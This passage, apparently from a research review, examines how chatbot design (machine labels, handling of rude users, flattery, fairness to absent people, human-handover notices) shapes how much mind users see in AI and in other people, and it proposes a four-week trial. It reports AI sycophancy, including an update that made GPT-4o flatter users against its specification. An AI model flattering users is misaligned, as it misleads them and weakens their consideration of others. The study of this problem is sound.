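The machine and tool videos did not detectably change the ratings. People who watched no video already thought that language models feel very little, so there was little room for a drop. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 other people. In that study, the machine video also made participants less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. Calling an AI a machine may make users more careful even if it hardly changes how much mind they see in it. Designers who want people to see less mind in a chatbot would probably achieve more by not marketing it as a companion than by reminding users that it is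 a machine.

If designers give an assistant a flat voice and very literal language so that nobody mistakes it for a human, millions of conversations with it could strengthen the association between autistic people and robots. Rizvi and colleagues point out that other people already call autistic people robotic for communicating in similar ways. Designers can make clear that the assistant is a machine without this risk by using a label, an icon or a plain description of what it can do.

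Advertising an AI's superhuman abilities may also encourage users to trust it too much, or remind them that it could take people's jobs, a worry that Gamez-Djokic and Waytz linked to hostility toward immigrants. One experiment with a robot that sees through walls is weak support for a marketing strategy with these risks.

### Deference to rude users

Bernays and colleagues provide the best evidence that rudeness to AI carries over to people, but they did not test whether an assistant that pushes back on rudeness would make users kinder to anyone. Such an assistant could easily annoy people, since "Shorter" is a reasonable instruction to give software and few users would want a lecture on manners in reply. People who write in a second language or prefer to be direct may also sound rude without meaning to. Gu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proposing that an assistant stay neutral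 about blunt commands and push back only when a prompt is demeaning. Their suggestion to point out uncivil requests is riskier, because the software would have to judge what counts as uncivil, which varies across cultures and friendships.

How the assistant pushes back also matters. If it says an insult hurt, it claims to have feelings. It could instead ask for civility and continue the task, which sets a limit without implying that it can suffer. Some users would probably still provoke it for fun.

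Gu and colleagues propose comparing a model that is as deferential as possible with one that is humble about what it knows but not subservient. Researchers should then look at how users talk to other people, since users might become more polite to the assistant because it works better that way and stay just as curt with colleagues.

### Flattery and people who aren't there

The evidence is strongest for reducing flattery, because sycophantic replies made people less willing to make amends in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The main drawback is commercial, since participants in these experiments preferred and trusted the sycophantic models more, according to Gu and colleagues. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, so they can reward flattery unintentionally. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* warns that users who spend a lot of time with such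 models may find their views constantly confirmed, without the friction another person would provide.

A chatbot can flatter users less and still be unfair to other people. Suppose a user complains that their sister keeps calling to ask where they are. The chatbot could tell the user that they overreacted without mentioning the sister's feelings. It could also sympathize with the user and add that the sister may be worried. Only the second reply gives the user a reason to think about what the sister is thinking or feeling.

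Research on infrahumanization offers indirect evidence that this would help, because the effect disappeared when people took an outsider's perspective. But a chatbot gets only the user's side of the story. If the sister is controlling or violent, a charitable guess about her motives could make the user doubt their own judgment. A fair-minded chatbot should therefore ask what happened before it suggests an explanation, and should not invent excuses for someone it has no information about.

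An experiment could separate the effects of fairness and criticism. All participants would describe a real conflict and get the same verdict on who was at fault, but only half would also read about what the other person might have felt. Researchers would then ask participants how much they think the other person can feel, and check a week later whether they had contacted that person.

### Notice when a human takes over

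Gu and colleagues recommend telling users when a human takes over from an AI, as do Kim and McGill. This costs a company almost nothing, and customers have a right to know who is reading their messages. But users may not treat the next person better just because they know that person is human. In the experiments by Tey and colleagues, people who had worked with an AI judged Taylor's caption more harshly even though they believed Taylor was human.

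A more personal notice might work better, such as one that gives the employee's first name and mentions that they have read the conversation, which would also save the customer from repeating it. However, employees may not want to give their names to angry strangers, so companies should let them use a pseudonym. Customers will stop believing such notices if companies attach them to bots. Researchers could randomly show customers no notice, a plain notice or a personal one, then compare how politely the customers write and how much they think the employee can feel. The researchers would also have to compare customers who were equally frustrated at the handover.

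Lawmakers have mostly dealt with the opposite problem, in which people might mistake a machine for a human. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. They don't have to give the opening notice more than once a day. California's SB 243 requires a notice if a companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break. Both laws exclude bots that companies use only for customer service. The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of systems and requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious, but it does not require repeated reminders.

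None of these three laws requires a company to tell a customer that a human has taken over. The laws do require reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but these may have little effect on how much mind users see in it, since an animal such as a dog can feel without being human. Participants in the ten-country survey knew they were talking to a chatbot, and most still rated it as conscious when asked.

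### What the companies' documents settle

Anthropic and OpenAI publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, but these leave much of an AI's character to judgment. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that shows sensitivity in real decisions. That goal seems to favour fairness toward absent people and rule out flattery, but a virtuous agent could still be warm or reserved.

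OpenAI's guidance on tone used to be more specific. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, described the default style as warm, empathetic and helpful, and explained how it could be adapted. The October 2025 *Model Spec* allowed customization as long as it did not override any principle ranked above a guideline. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained how OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed advice on style.

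These values could support different characters. If a lonely user wants a companion that always agrees with them, faithfulness to human intent would favour providing one, but care for the user and the interests of the user's friends might count against it. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, so users who ask for a warm companion may get a warmer one than Kim and McGill would advise. Anthropic faces a different difficulty, because users may take its openness about Claude's possible moral status as a hint that Claude has feelings, even if Claude never says so.

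Writing down a principle also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI attributed this to giving the wrong weight to some of the feedback it used in training. Finding out how a chatbot affects its users therefore requires testing the chatbot itself.

### A trial of two characters

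A trial could assign people to one of two characters built on the same model, or to no AI. One character would be a warm companion that speaks of its feelings, praises the user and readily takes their side. The other would be a courteous assistant that says plainly that it is a machine, disagrees when it has reason to and brings up the point of view of people the user complains about. People assigned to either character would talk to it about their day for ten minutes each evening for four weeks. The third group would spend the same time on word puzzles and agree not to use chatbots. Some would use them anyway, so the researchers should ask about this every week but still analyse everyone in their assigned group.

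Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to finish the trial to detect a difference of d = 0.2. If a quarter dropped out, they would need to recruit about 1,600 in total. They should choose one main outcome in advance, preferably perceived experience, which earlier trials left out.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Perceived experience | How strongly a particular call-centre worker would feel pain, embarrassment and relief in described situations |
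| Perceived agency | How far the worker sets their own goals and could have acted differently after making a mistake |
| Moral standing | How wrong it would be to mock the worker behind their back, even if they never found out |
| Conduct | How politely participants write to a real person who makes a small mistake, and how much of a bonus they share with that person |

Questions about specific situations should leave more room for answers to change than a question about whether adults can feel. The question about mockery requires a moral judgment in a case where the worker would feel nothing, so it helps separate moral standing from experience. Researchers could adapt the short agency and sentience scales from the Corion experiments to questions about people.

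Participants should rate the worker before they rate any AI. They should also report how much they like the worker and what mood they are in, and rate the worker on unflattering human traits such as jealousy. In the final week, half of the participants would answer right after a conversation, and the other half would wait a day. Everyone would answer again a month after the trial. The people who score politeness should not know which group a participant was in.

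If users of both characters saw less feeling in the worker than the puzzle group did, changing an AI's character would not be enough to solve the problem. If only the companion's users did, some part of its character would be responsible, and a second trial could vary its warmth, its claims about feelings and its flattery separately. If users were ruder but saw just as much feeling in the worker, their rudeness would more likely be a habit they had picked up. The courteous assistant might even lead its users to see more feeling in the worker than the puzzle group does, if regularly hearing the other side of a story makes people think more about what others feel.
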